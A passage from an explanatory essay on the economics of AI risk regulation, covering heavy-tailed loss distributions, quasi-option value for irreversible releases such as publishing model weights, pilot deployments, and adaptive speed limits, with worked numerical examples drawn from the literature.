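His most useful objection for someone setting a robustness requirement is that the theorem includes no policies. If every option has an infinite expected loss, there is no way to choose between them by comparing expected losses. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, for example, the damage they would do should not affect spending on asteroid defence. Similarly, a requirement on an AI system should depend on the losses that the requirement could prevent.

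### The prior and the cap

The theorem can build in pessimism through the tail of its prior. Weitzman's prior gives every value of s some weight that no finite set of observations can remove. He acknowledges that the answer would be finite under a prior that fell faster than any power of s. His choice is reasonable if nobody knows of a limit on s. But if physics or engineering sets one, a prior that ignores it gives disaster a higher probability than the evidence supports. Treating an estimate of s as exact is the opposite mistake, since ten observations can't justify a probability as low as 1 in 100 billion trillion.

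Much of the heavier tail remains even when s has an upper limit. In the example with ten observations, suppose s cannot exceed five times its estimated value. The expected loss is then finite, but the chance of a result ten estimated standard deviations below the average is still about 1 in 1.4 million.

Weitzman's main answer to his critics is that removing the infinity leaves a large number that depends on the chosen limit. If people value a life at 100 times yearly consumption, his formula puts the floor at 1% of today's consumption, where an extra unit of consumption is worth about 10,000 times as much as today. If they value it at 1,000 times yearly consumption, the floor is 0.1% and an extra unit is worth about a million times as much. A 1-in-a-million chance of reaching the floor therefore adds 1% of today's value to the expected value of an extra unit in the first case and 100% in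 the second. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

How much the cap matters depends on the exponent. If the most a failure can cost is H, the average loss under the Pareto law is m + m·[1 − (m/H)^(a − 1)]/(a − 1). With a minimum loss of $1 million, this gives:

| Tail exponent | Cap of $10 billion | Cap of $1 trillion | Cap of $100 trillion | No cap |
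|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| 1.1 | $7.0 million | $8.5 million | $9.4 million | $11 million |
| 0.65 | $70 million | $358 million | $1.8 billion | Infinite |

At an exponent of 1.1, most of the case for strictness holds under any of these caps, but at 0.65 the answer depends largely on the cap. Raising the cap from $10 billion to $100 trillion then lowers the break-even rate for an agent with $1 billion a year in benefits from about 14 failures a year to about one every two years.

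Many AI systems can cause only a limited amount of harm. Weitzman's argument applies to risks that could affect the whole of human welfare, and he accepts that it is much weaker when only a small part of a society's assets is at risk. It is therefore much weaker for an agent that can refund at most $100 per customer, as long as a single error cannot spread to millions of customers.

### Measured tails

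Nobody appears to have measured a tail exponent for the financial losses from AI incidents. Alfi and Cone (2026), in *Mapping the unknown*, explain that there is no consistent system for tracking those losses. Existing databases measure other things. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the severity of harms from 1 to 5, and *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats those ratings as a ranking, so a 4 need not be twice as bad as a 2. *RiskNet* (2026) groups news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and finds that the number of reports per incident, which is a measure of publicity, follows a power law with an exponent of about 2.53.

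Perhaps the closest evidence comes from banks. In *AI and Operational Losses* (2025), McLemore and Mihov studied 36 large American bank holding companies using confidential records of losses from fraud, system failures and similar causes. Banks that invested one standard deviation more in AI had 24% higher losses and more extreme ones. However, the records don't show which losses AI caused, and the analysis doesn't estimate a tail exponent.

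*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that the tail is getting heavier. The number of incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, according to a rough index that Trout and colleagues warn is too noisy for strong conclusions. Over a similar period, the largest losses seem to have grown. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, a solar company sued Google, claiming that false statements in Google's AI search results had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. An 80% fall in frequency would leave the expected loss unchanged if the average loss per incident rose fivefold. But a few cases are not enough to establish a tail exponent, and Trout and colleagues conclude only that losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed".

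Cyber losses are a common substitute. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, used a commercial database of 132,126 cyber events from 2008 to 2020. Only 3,792 included both a financial loss and enough information about the company. The estimated tail exponents were mostly below 0.5, which would make the average loss infinite. Among 719 malicious data breaches, the average loss was $24.9 million and the median was $530,000.

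According to Chen and Wang's review, other researchers have found exponents of 0.6–0.7 for both cyber losses and nuclear accidents, and 0.7–1.2 for operational losses at banks. Chen and Wang also report exponents below 1 for the financial returns from some innovations, so rare successes may also dominate a technology's average benefit.

An exponent below 1 is evidence of a heavy tail, but it does not show that the tail continues forever. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that the exponent for the number of records stolen by hackers fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. But the very largest breaches were smaller than a pure Pareto law would predict. A capped Pareto law and a lognormal distribution fitted about equally well, and both have finite averages.

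Cyber data have further limits as a guide to AI. Companies often hide breaches, and the few events with a known cost may not be typical. Failures of AI systems may also be more closely linked. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) notes that companies that share a model can all suffer losses at once. An exponent estimated from separate losses at individual companies could therefore understate the tail for society. But an AI system with narrow permissions may have a much lower cap on losses than a corporate network.

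For these reasons, the cyber figures are better suited to testing a requirement than to forecasting. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) similarly uses past cyber and software losses to check that its scenarios cover a realistic range of severity, but not to estimate how often AI agents will fail.

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) starts with a distribution borrowed from a similar process without AI, then adds a small probability of a draw from a heavier tail. Experts choose that probability and the tail's exponent until data are available. This is a sensible way to begin, but experts could easily build in a pessimistic prior. They should be able to name the past losses or the mechanism behind their numbers, including when they assume a thin tail.

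A developer can also change the tail directly by limiting the agent's permissions. Suppose the agent's losses have a tail exponent of 0.65, which is in the range researchers have found for cyber losses. If the limits lowered its maximum possible loss from $1 trillion to $10 billion, the average loss would fall by about 80%, even if the agent failed just as often. With an exponent of 1.1, the same limits would cut the average by only 17%.

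## Putting a price on an irreversible step

The break-even calculation for the AI agent compared deploying it with never deploying it, but a developer can usually also deploy it later. If people will know more about the danger by then, and nobody can reverse the deployment, deploying today gives up the chance to use that knowledge. In the 1970s, economists studying forests and wilderness worked out how much that chance is worth.

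### Averaging too early

The economist Burton Weisbrod argued in 1964 that people place extra value on keeping something available, such as a park, when they are unsure whether they will want it. Graham-Tomasi (1993) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that this extra value comes from risk aversion, the willingness to accept a lower average outcome in exchange for less uncertainty.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) found that people who may later learn more about what wild land is worth have a reason to hold back from developing it irreversibly, even if they are not risk-averse. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) reached a similar result for a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its expected value choose the irreversible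 option too often, even if they care only about averages.

Expected-loss reasoning can use averages without repeating the planners' mistake, which is to average too early. If they will know next year whether the forest is valuable, they can keep the forest if it is and build the road if it isn't. They should work out the best choice in each case and then average the results. If they average the forest's value first, they get a single plan for both cases.

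### The two-period rule

*Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) sets out the simplest version of the rule, using two periods and a tract of land. The same steps work for a company deciding whether to publish the weights of an AI model. Suppose publishing now rather than later brings a gain g in the first period. In the second period, publication brings a further gain G if the model is harmless or a loss L if it is dangerous. The probability that it is dangerous is p, and everyone will find out whether it is before the second period begins. A discount factor a converts second-period amounts into today's values.

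The two plans have these expected values:

publish now: g + a[(1 − p)G − pL]

wait, and publish only if the model is harmless: a(1 − p)G

The term a(1 − p)G appears in both, because the company collects the later gain from a harmless model either way. Subtracting one line from the other leaves a short rule. Publish now only if

g > apL

The company should act now only if the first-period gain exceeds the discounted expected loss in the cases where it would want to reverse the decision. The later gain G does not appear in this condition, so a model's long-run benefits, however large, are a weak argument for releasing it early unless waiting would forfeit them.

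Now suppose that publishing early gains $40 million, that the second period brings a gain of $100 million with probability 0.9 or a loss of $500 million with probability 0.1, and that there is no discounting. In millions of dollars:

| Plan | Model harmless (90%) | Model dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 140 | −460 | 80 |
| Wait, then publish without learning anything | 100 | −500 | 40 |
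| Wait, learn, and publish only if harmless | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting to learn is the best plan, even if the company is 90% sure that the model is harmless and publication has a positive expected value in each period. The $40 million gain from publishing early is smaller than the $50 million expected loss that the company cannot reverse. The company reaches this conclusion without raising the probability of disaster or giving the worst case extra weight.

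The rule assumes that the information arrives whether or not the company publishes, that publication is completely irreversible, and that waiting keeps every option open. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives climate policy as a case where the last assumption fails. Governments may be unable to recover what they spend on cutting emissions, but they may also be unable to reverse the warming that occurs while they wait for better science.

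### The premium and the value of information

In the example, quasi-option value (the premium for delay) is $50 million, the difference between the value of waiting to learn ($90 million) and of waiting without learning ($40 million). The value of information is the difference between the value of the best plan with the information and of the best plan without it. This is only $10 million, because the best plan without the information is to publish now, which is worth $80 million.

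Economists at first treated quasi-option value and the expected value of information as equivalent. Conrad (1980) did so in *Quasi-Option Value and the Expected Value of Information*, giving a numerical example in which the two matched. Hanemann (1989) later showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that they are distinct. As Graham-Tomasi points out, Conrad's numbers matched because he had implicitly assumed that waiting was the best first step with or without the information. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, describe quasi-option value as a conditional value of information. It measures what the information is worth to someone who has already decided not to act in the first period, and it is never smaller than the ordinary value of information.

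Changing the gain from publishing early shows how the two figures separate. The amounts are again in millions of dollars:

| Gain from publishing early | Publish now | Wait to learn | Quasi-option value | Value of information | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 90 | 50 | 50 | Wait |
| 40 | 80 | 90 | 50 | 10 | Wait |
| 60 | 100 | 90 | 50 | 0 | Publish now |

In the last row, the company should publish at once even though quasi-option value is still $50 million. A positive quasi-option value therefore doesn't justify waiting by itself. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, trace one published dispute to a confusion between quasi-option value, which is never negative, and the net advantage of waiting, which can be negative. They quote Arrow and Fisher's view that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual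 way".

The premium corrects a calculation that ignores learning. Such a calculation values publishing at 80 and waiting at 40. Subtracting the premium of 50 from the value of publishing gives 30, so waiting wins by the correct margin of 10. But a decision tree that includes the option to wait and learn already values waiting at 90. An analyst who added the premium to that would get 140 and would wrongly reject early publication whenever it gained between $50 million and $100 million. The OECD chapter quotes a textbook's warning that someone who already knows how to plan for learning has no reason to calculate quasi-option value.

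The opposite error is to compare the whole value of publishing now, 80, with the premium alone, 50, which makes publishing now look better. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that the company must also count what it could gain by publishing later without learning anything. In the example this is 40, which brings the total for waiting back to 90, more than the 80 from publishing now.

The names add to the confusion. In the 1985 paper, Graham-Tomasi calls the 50 a "quasi-option tax", since it works like a tax on acting early. The OECD's preferred definition of quasi-option value would give 10 here, as would a related measure from finance, the option value of Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A company or regulator that reports an "option value" should say which plans it compared.

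### How large the premium can be

Fisher and Hanemann estimated the premium for a remote part of Mexico where a wild relative of corn grows. Breeders hoped to use the plant to create a perennial corn that farmers would not have to replant every year. Under partly hypothetical assumptions, there was a 25% chance that preserving the area would bring any such benefit, worth at most $6.82 billion. The expected future benefit was $3.11 billion from developing the land and $0.76 billion from preserving it. Even so, the premium was $328 million, so development should have gone ahead only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than this amount.

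Studies of quasi-option value in real decisions are scarce. The OECD describes one from 2002 on forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that this effect mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to other countries. Similarly, someone pricing the release of an AI model could make a larger error by leaving out other people's losses than by leaving out quasi-option value.

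Graham-Tomasi proves that the premium grows when the possible outcomes are more spread out around the same average. Suppose the chance that the model is dangerous is 1% instead of 10%, but the loss is $5.9 billion instead of $500 million. Publishing now is still worth $80 million on average, but waiting to learn is worth $99 million, up from $90 million. The rarer but larger irreversible harm gives the company a stronger reason to wait, even though the company is 99% sure, rather than 90% sure, that the model is harmless.

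The calculation assumes the company will learn for certain whether the model is dangerous, but an obscure danger may be harder to find than a common one. If a year of research could not change anyone's decision, the premium would be zero no matter how large the possible loss.

### From a reason to wait to a robustness requirement

The rule g > apL also sets a limit on p. With $40 million to gain and $500 million to lose, the company should publish now only if the chance that the model is dangerous is below 8%. If no more information were coming, the company would have to choose between publishing now and never publishing, and it could accept any chance below about 23%. The prospect of learning more makes the limit almost three times as strict, even though the estimated chance of danger stays the same.

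This is the earlier break-even formula, b/L, except that b now includes only the benefits the developer would lose by waiting, instead of all the benefits the system would bring. Suppose the agent with $1 billion a year in benefits would run for 20 years, could not be withdrawn, and is either safe or certain to cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. If the developer had to deploy it now or never, the developer could accept up to about a 1 in 50 chance that the agent is dangerous. If one year of research would settle whether it is safe, the developer would lose only one year's benefits by waiting, and the limit would fall to about 1 in 1,000.

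A regulator can enforce this limit by forbidding the irreversible step until the developer has evidence that rules out the dangerous case or shows that it is unlikely enough. This rule becomes a robustness requirement if "dangerous" means that the system fails badly more often than a permitted rate. In the publication example, the developer would have to be at least 92% sure that the model stays within that rate. The permitted rate depends on the size of the losses from failures, and how sure the developer must be depends partly on the prospect of learning.

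The highest acceptable probability that the model is dangerous should rise from 8% to about 17% once there is nothing more to learn. Suppose that after the year of research the company still sees a 12% chance of danger and expects no further evidence. Publishing then has an expected value of $28 million, so the company should publish, even though 12% would have been too high a year earlier. A regulator who kept the 8% limit after learning had stopped would need some other justification for it.

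An imperfect test can still justify delaying publication, but only if it makes few errors. Suppose the company will publish if the model passes. If the test never rejects a harmless model but misses 20% of dangerous ones, waiting for the result is worth $80 million, the same as publishing now. If it misses more than 20%, publishing now is better. Waiting is also worth no more than publishing now if the test catches every dangerous model but rejects one harmless model in nine.

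Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, analyses a gate of this kind for the most capable AI systems. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed capping the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe that each leading company may create, for example at 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. In Gan's model, a lab that would exceed such a cap has to slow down and move computing power from building stronger models to safety research. Because a rival could catch up, Gan also requires that no stage of development arrive more than 12 months late.

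In Gan's main scenario, the final model's risk would be 57 times the ceiling without additional safety work. Research would have to halve the risk almost six times, which would take at least 17 months even with all the lab's computing power. In the plan Gan studies most closely, the lab initially does only safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. Because its computing power has grown in the meantime, development takes a smaller share, and the lab can keep using the rest for safety research. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet both the ceiling and the deadline, a version of the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed.

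The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the scenario is far from an optimist's view. It also depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Research in Gan's model reduces the danger, whereas in the two-period rule the company only finds out whether the danger exists. Either effect can make waiting worthwhile, but only the value of finding out is quasi-option value.

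### A risk-neutral planner who adopts AI slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends the argument from one release to a whole economy, which can adopt a technology such as generative AI one sector at a time. The planner in their model is risk-neutral, which means it considers only the average outcome, but it still has what they call a precautionary motive.

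Each sector starts with an old technology whose quality grows by 2% a year. The new technology starts equally good and improves faster, by 2.6% a year in one version and 3.8% in another. It may also turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case the disaster arrives at a random time, after 20 years on average. From then on, each sector that uses the new technology suffers yearly damage between one and five times its output. Any sector that has adopted it by then has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back.

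Each year without a disaster lowers society's estimate of the chance that one is coming, so an initial estimate of 20% falls to about 8% after 20 such years. The model assumes that the estimate falls at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology.

A sector should adopt the new technology once

yearly gain > μ × λ × η × loss from being unable to switch back

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ (0.05) is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, and η (0.5) is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. This is the two-period rule again, with the gain from acting now on the left and the expected irreversible loss on the right.

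If the old technology produces 1 unit a year and the new one produces e^q, the yearly gain is e^q − 1 and the loss is

1/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)e^q/(ρ − g_N)

The discount rate ρ is 4%, g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies, and δ is the damage as a multiple of the sector's output. The first term is the value of the old technology's future output, which the sector can no longer produce. The second is the amount by which future damage exceeds the new technology's output.

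If the initial probability of disaster is 20%, adoption should start in the least dangerous sectors and speed up as confidence grows. Adoption reaches every sector after about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and after almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster is adopted more slowly, because they assume that damage grows with the technology's capabilities. A system that writes better, for example, can also produce better disinformation. In the most dangerous sectors, when growth is 2.6%, being unable to switch back costs the equivalent of about 286 years of the new technology's current output, beyond the value of the old technology. At 3.8% it costs 2,000 years' worth, because growth almost cancels the discounting of future damage. When they hold the damage constant instead, in the *Online Appendix* (2024),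 adoption is much faster and higher growth speeds it up. The model does not work for growth above the 4% discount rate, because the technology's value would become infinite.

Firms in the model adopt too early when left alone because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage it imposes on others would correct this, but regulators may not know enough to set a different tax for every sector. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors choose freely while high-damage sectors must wait until a set date, giving the technology time to build up a safe record. They prove that some policy of this kind improves on leaving firms alone whenever firms bear less than the full damage.

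The 20% starting probability is not low. Acemoglu and Lensman took a median estimate of about 10% for existential risk from a survey of AI experts and doubled it to include lesser misuse. To see how much depends on it, suppose that the new technology is already about 10% better than the old one (q = 0.1) and grows at 2.6% a year. As a share of what a sector would produce in a year with the old technology, the two sides of the adoption condition are:

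| Damage after a disaster, as a multiple of output | Yearly gain from adopting | Expected loss at a 20% chance of disaster | Expected loss at a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 25% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 10.5% | 104% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 183% | 18.3% |

At 20%, a sector should adopt only if its damage multiple is below 0.63. The lowest multiple in the model is 1, so no sector adopts. At 2%, the threshold rises to 3.03, and about half of the sectors adopt immediately.

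The starting probability of disaster also accounts for much of the 40 to 60 years. If it were 2% and nothing else changed, the new technology would reach every sector after about 14 years at the lower growth rate and about 23 at the higher one. Some delay is therefore optimal even for a planner who is 98% confident that no disaster is coming, but delays of 40 years or more depend on a much higher starting probability.

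## How learning changes the case for waiting

In the publication example, the prospect of learning made waiting worth $90 million, compared with $80 million for publishing at once. But the company could only publish or wait in the first period, and the information would arrive either way. When people can choose how much to do, or can learn only by using a system, the prospect of learning is sometimes a reason to do more now.

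### Epstein's condition

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that for an all-or-nothing irreversible step, expecting better information can only strengthen the case for waiting. Whatever their attitude to risk, someone who would wait for a poor test would also wait for a better one, because the result is useful only if they haven't yet taken the step.

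Many decisions are about how much to do, but publishing a model's weights is all or nothing, because one public copy is enough for everyone. The same figures can instead describe an AI system that hospitals would build into their work and could not later remove. Full deployment again gains $40 million this year, then next year either gains $100 million (90% likely) or loses $500 million. Deploying in a tenth of the hospitals brings a tenth of each gain or loss.

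Epstein's condition concerns how doing slightly more now would affect the best result people could achieve later. That effect depends on what they will believe by then, and better information makes their beliefs more extreme. For example, an estimated 10% chance of danger might move to 0% or 100%. If the effect is a concave function of the probabilities, it is worse on average across the extreme beliefs than at the original 10%, so people who expect better information should do less now. If the function is convex, the effect is better on average and they should do more. If it is neither, the answer depends on the particular information.

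Deploying the system in one more tenth of the hospitals this year brings in $4 million. If nobody learns anything, the company will deploy everywhere next year anyway, so the early deployment doesn't change next year's result and is worth the full $4 million. If the company will find out whether the system is dangerous, the early deployment adds a 10% chance of a $50 million loss it could have avoided, an expected cost of $5 million. The extra tenth is then worth minus $1 million, and the company should hold back.

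Epstein also found an example in which the prospect of learning can weaken the case for waiting. A person divides their wealth among three periods, and will learn something about the return on their second-period savings before choosing how much to save then. The person has a reason to save more in the first period, because money spent then is gone when the news arrives, but also a reason to spend more, because the news will help them invest well and so make them better off on average. In Weitzman's notation, where an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), the prospect of learning leads the person to save more if η is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it is exactly 1.

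### Prudence and risk aversion

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found a similar conflict in decisions about pollution. In their model, people use a substance, such as a fuel that releases carbon dioxide, over two periods. The damage comes in the second period and depends on total use across both. Scientists learn more about the damage before people decide how much to use in the second period.

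Better science has two opposing effects on how much people should use in the first period. It lets people match their later use to the true danger, so they can expect a better future and have less reason to make sacrifices today. But it also makes their future consumption harder to predict, because their later use will depend on what scientists find, and people who prepare for uncertainty will respond by using less today.

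The balance depends on the utility function v. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes a person save. Gollier and colleagues proved that better information leads to earlier prevention only if P > 2A. In the common case where relative risk aversion is a constant η, A is η/C and P is (η + 1)/C at consumption C, so the condition becomes η < 1.

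Even this rule is not fully general. If the risk is small, the damage has only two possible levels, or v belongs to a family that includes the standard utility functions, the rule is enough to determine how better information affects use today. Gollier and colleagues showed that, for any other v, better information reduces use today in some cases and increases it in others.

If relative risk aversion is 2, a value Weitzman considered plausible, P is 3/C and 2A is 4/C, so the condition fails. Someone who assumes high risk aversion to give catastrophes more weight therefore can't also cite this effect as a reason to act before the scientific evidence arrives. Gollier and colleagues note that published estimates of relative risk aversion range from 0.1 to 100, which makes it hard to be confident whether the condition holds.

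Irreversibility is a separate reason for caution. In the model, people may be unable to remove the substance faster than it decays. When they can't, better information makes it more valuable to have released less. In one simulation with a risk-aversion parameter of 0.5, learning cut first-period use from 10 to 4 without this constraint and to below 2 with it. With a parameter of 2, the effects worked against each other, and more information sometimes lowered and sometimes raised first-period use.

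The hospital calculation adds up dollars without risk aversion, so only the irreversibility effect is present. Someone who adds risk aversion to such a calculation, perhaps to make it more cautious, has to check whether the prospect of learning strengthens or weakens the case for waiting.

### How widely the effect holds

In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue that economists had become too doubtful about the irreversibility effect, the tendency of learning to favour keeping options open. They object that conditions like Gollier and colleagues' are sufficient for the effect but not necessary. The two positions are closer than they look, because Gollier and colleagues wanted a rule that covers every possible improvement in information. Without their condition, learning can still favour caution in a particular case, as it did over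 part of the range in their own simulation with a parameter of 2.

Narain and colleagues also argue that the irreversibility effect holds in one of Epstein's apparent counterexamples. In the example, a firm must order its machines now but can hire workers after it learns more about the price of its product. Under some conditions, the prospect of learning leads the firm to order more machines, which looks less cautious. But Narain and colleagues measure the firm's flexibility by how much it will be able to produce, since that is what the firm cares about. If workers are a poor substitute for machines, a firm with few machines can't expand when the price turns out to be high, so ordering more machines keeps more options open.

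The same reasoning applies to AI safety. A developer who builds monitoring tools before knowing whether they will be needed makes an irreversible investment, but the tools may leave more choices later, so doing less is not always more flexible.

The effect does fail in Epstein's savings problem when people care much more about steady consumption than about total consumption. In simulations that separated this preference from risk aversion, Narain and colleagues found that the preference for steady consumption caused the failure. They consider the case somewhat special because analysts usually add up an investment's benefits over time. The only other failure they discuss involves an oddly shaped benefit function. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2005) adds a useful test: the effect holds if information becomes more valuable as people keep more options open.

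The prospect of learning gives someone setting a robustness requirement a reason to delay an irreversible step, provided that they add up gains and losses over time and that the information will arrive without deployment. For AI, the second condition is doubtful.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

People may learn about an AI system's harms as time passes, even if nobody deploys it (learning by waiting), or only by using it (learning by doing). Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who thinks AI's risks are real but that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". If Altman is right, a company that waits gives up the system's benefits without learning about its harms.

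In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) uses a two-period model in which the chance of detecting that a system is harmful equals the share of possible users who adopt it in the first period. If a tenth of them adopt a harmful system, there is a 10% chance that anyone will notice the harm in time for the next decision.

Suppose a system brings $100 million a year at full scale, but a harmful one also causes $500 million a year in damage. Over two years without discounting, Gans's model gives these best first-year scales:

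| Chance that the system is harmful | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full | Full |
| 15% | Full | Full | 71% |
| 22% | None | Full | 44% |
| 30% | None | Full | None |
| 40% | None | None | None |

When people can withdraw the system, learning by doing favours faster adoption. At a 30% chance of harm, the first year of full use has an expected loss of $50 million. But full use will reveal whether the system is harmful, and the 70% chance that it is harmless is worth $70 million in the second year, so the trial is worth $20 million overall.

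When people can't withdraw the system, the chance to learn moves both optimists and pessimists toward partial adoption. At 15%, someone who would otherwise adopt fully should leave some users out in case the news is bad, and at 22%, someone who would otherwise refuse should adopt partially to learn more.

Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which information arrives at a fixed rate however many people use the system. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed lab learning when they found that a planner should adopt AI gradually. Under lab learning, the prospect of information gives nobody a reason to adopt faster, and it leads optimists to delay if adoption is irreversible. Much of the disagreement between the two papers is therefore about whether wider use produces more information.

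How much developers can learn about a harm before release probably depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work best when the process they study stays the same in real use, as in drug trials. They are less informative when people change their behaviour in response to a system. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and still change how people behave once widely used. But a developer can test whether a model gives dangerous instructions without releasing it.

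### A pilot at one tenth scale

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommended small-scale experiments over a pause in development, so that people find harms while they can still limit the damage. The hospital system shows how much such an experiment could be worth. Suppose the system's danger becomes visible only in use. The company then learns nothing by waiting. Waiting is worth $40 million, and full deployment is worth $80 million.

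Now suppose the company deploys the system in a tenth of the hospitals for a year, learns whether it is dangerous, and expands only if it is harmless. In millions of dollars, this is worth

4 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 89

The 4 is the pilot's early gain, the 90 is the expected gain from expanding a harmless system, and the 5 is the expected loss in the hospitals that are stuck with a dangerous one. The pilot is worth almost as much as the $90 million that waiting would be worth if the information arrived without a pilot. If the pilot hospitals could remove the system, the pilot would be worth $94 million.

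The calculation assumes that results arrive within a year, that the company acts on them, and that a tenth of the hospitals brings a tenth of the gains and losses. Above all, it assumes that harms at small scale reveal harms at large scale. If the pilot exposes a dangerous system only with probability q, and the company expands whenever it sees no harm, the pilot is worth 44 + 45q:

| Chance that the pilot exposes a dangerous system | Value of the pilot |
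|---|---|
| 100% | $89 million |
| 80% | $80 million |
| 50% | $66.5 million |
| 10% | $48.5 million |

The pilot beats full deployment only if it exposes a dangerous system more than 80% of the time. Under Gans's assumption that the chance of detection equals the scale of use, a pilot at one-tenth scale would be far worse than full deployment. The best plan would then be to deploy in 90% of the hospitals, which is worth $80.5 million, hardly more than deploying in all of them.

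A pilot is most informative about frequent harms. A dangerous system that causes visible incidents at random would need to cause about 16 a year at full scale to have an 80% chance of causing at least one during a year-long pilot at one-tenth of that scale. A system whose danger is a single catastrophe every few decades would almost certainly pass.

Some harms appear only at large scale, such as the same failure in every hospital at once. An attacker might ignore a small deployment and strike once the system controls enough to be worth attacking.

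Passing a pilot can create false confidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) point out in *Robust Technology Regulation* that when harms are rare and extreme, each period without a disaster makes a developer more optimistic, perhaps just enough to continue. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous, and a dangerous system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each year. After five years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen only to 7.9%.

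### Testing before release

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage policy. A regulator first decides whether a developer may release a system widely or must test it on a limited number of users. After a test, the regulator approves wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

They favor direct control because developers and regulators may disagree about the danger. A tax on actual harm works if both hold the same beliefs, but an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases too much. A regulator could correct the tax if it knew the developer's beliefs, but the developer could pay less by pretending to be pessimistic. In the model, limiting the test and requiring approval achieves the best outcome by the regulator's own estimate of the risk, and the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. The model assumes that developers are at least as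 optimistic as society, so it is a weaker guide when the regulator, rather than the developer, misjudges the risk.

The size of the test depends on how quickly information grows with the number of users. Guerreiro and colleagues let the chance of an informative result be (n/κ)^α, where n is the number of users in the test, κ is the number that guarantees a result, and α is below 1, so the first users provide the most information. If κ were all the hospitals and α were 0.5, a one-tenth pilot would have a 32% chance of showing whether the system is dangerous and would be worth about $58 million. The pilot would be worth more than full deployment only if α were below about 0.1. People setting a requirement are unlikely to know α precisely, but they should be able to explain why a small test would be so informative.

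Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that harm to other people grows in proportion to the number of users, and that the developer can reverse the first release. They treat irreversible release as a special case in which the future has no weight, so the regulator only compares expected benefits with expected harm. This treatment leaves out the hospital pilot, where the first tenth of the release is permanent but the company can still withhold the rest.

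They see Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example of such a limited rollout. A developer can usually cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers, so assuming reversibility is reasonable there. It would not be reasonable if the developer shared the weights, even with a small group.

### Speed limits for both kinds of learning

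In practice, people often learn both from using a system and from the passage of time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model both kinds of learning together. A firm chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can't scale it back down. Greater scale and more time can each reveal whether the technology is harmful, but some information may require both. For example, giving a drug to ten times as many people for a tenth as long would not reveal a side effect that takes five years to develop.

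They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale in each period that changes as the regulator learns. To set it, the regulator works out the path it would follow if it controlled the technology itself, given what it expects to learn along the way. The firm is free to stay below the cap.

The firm in the model knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also keener than society to scale up, because it gains more from success or suffers less from harm. If such a firm chooses to stay below the cap, perhaps because it has seen a worrying result, society would want it to stay there too. A cap lets the firm act on bad news but stops it from acting on too much optimism. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when there are finitely many possible scales, no other policy offers the same guarantee without giving the regulator a reason to abandon it later.

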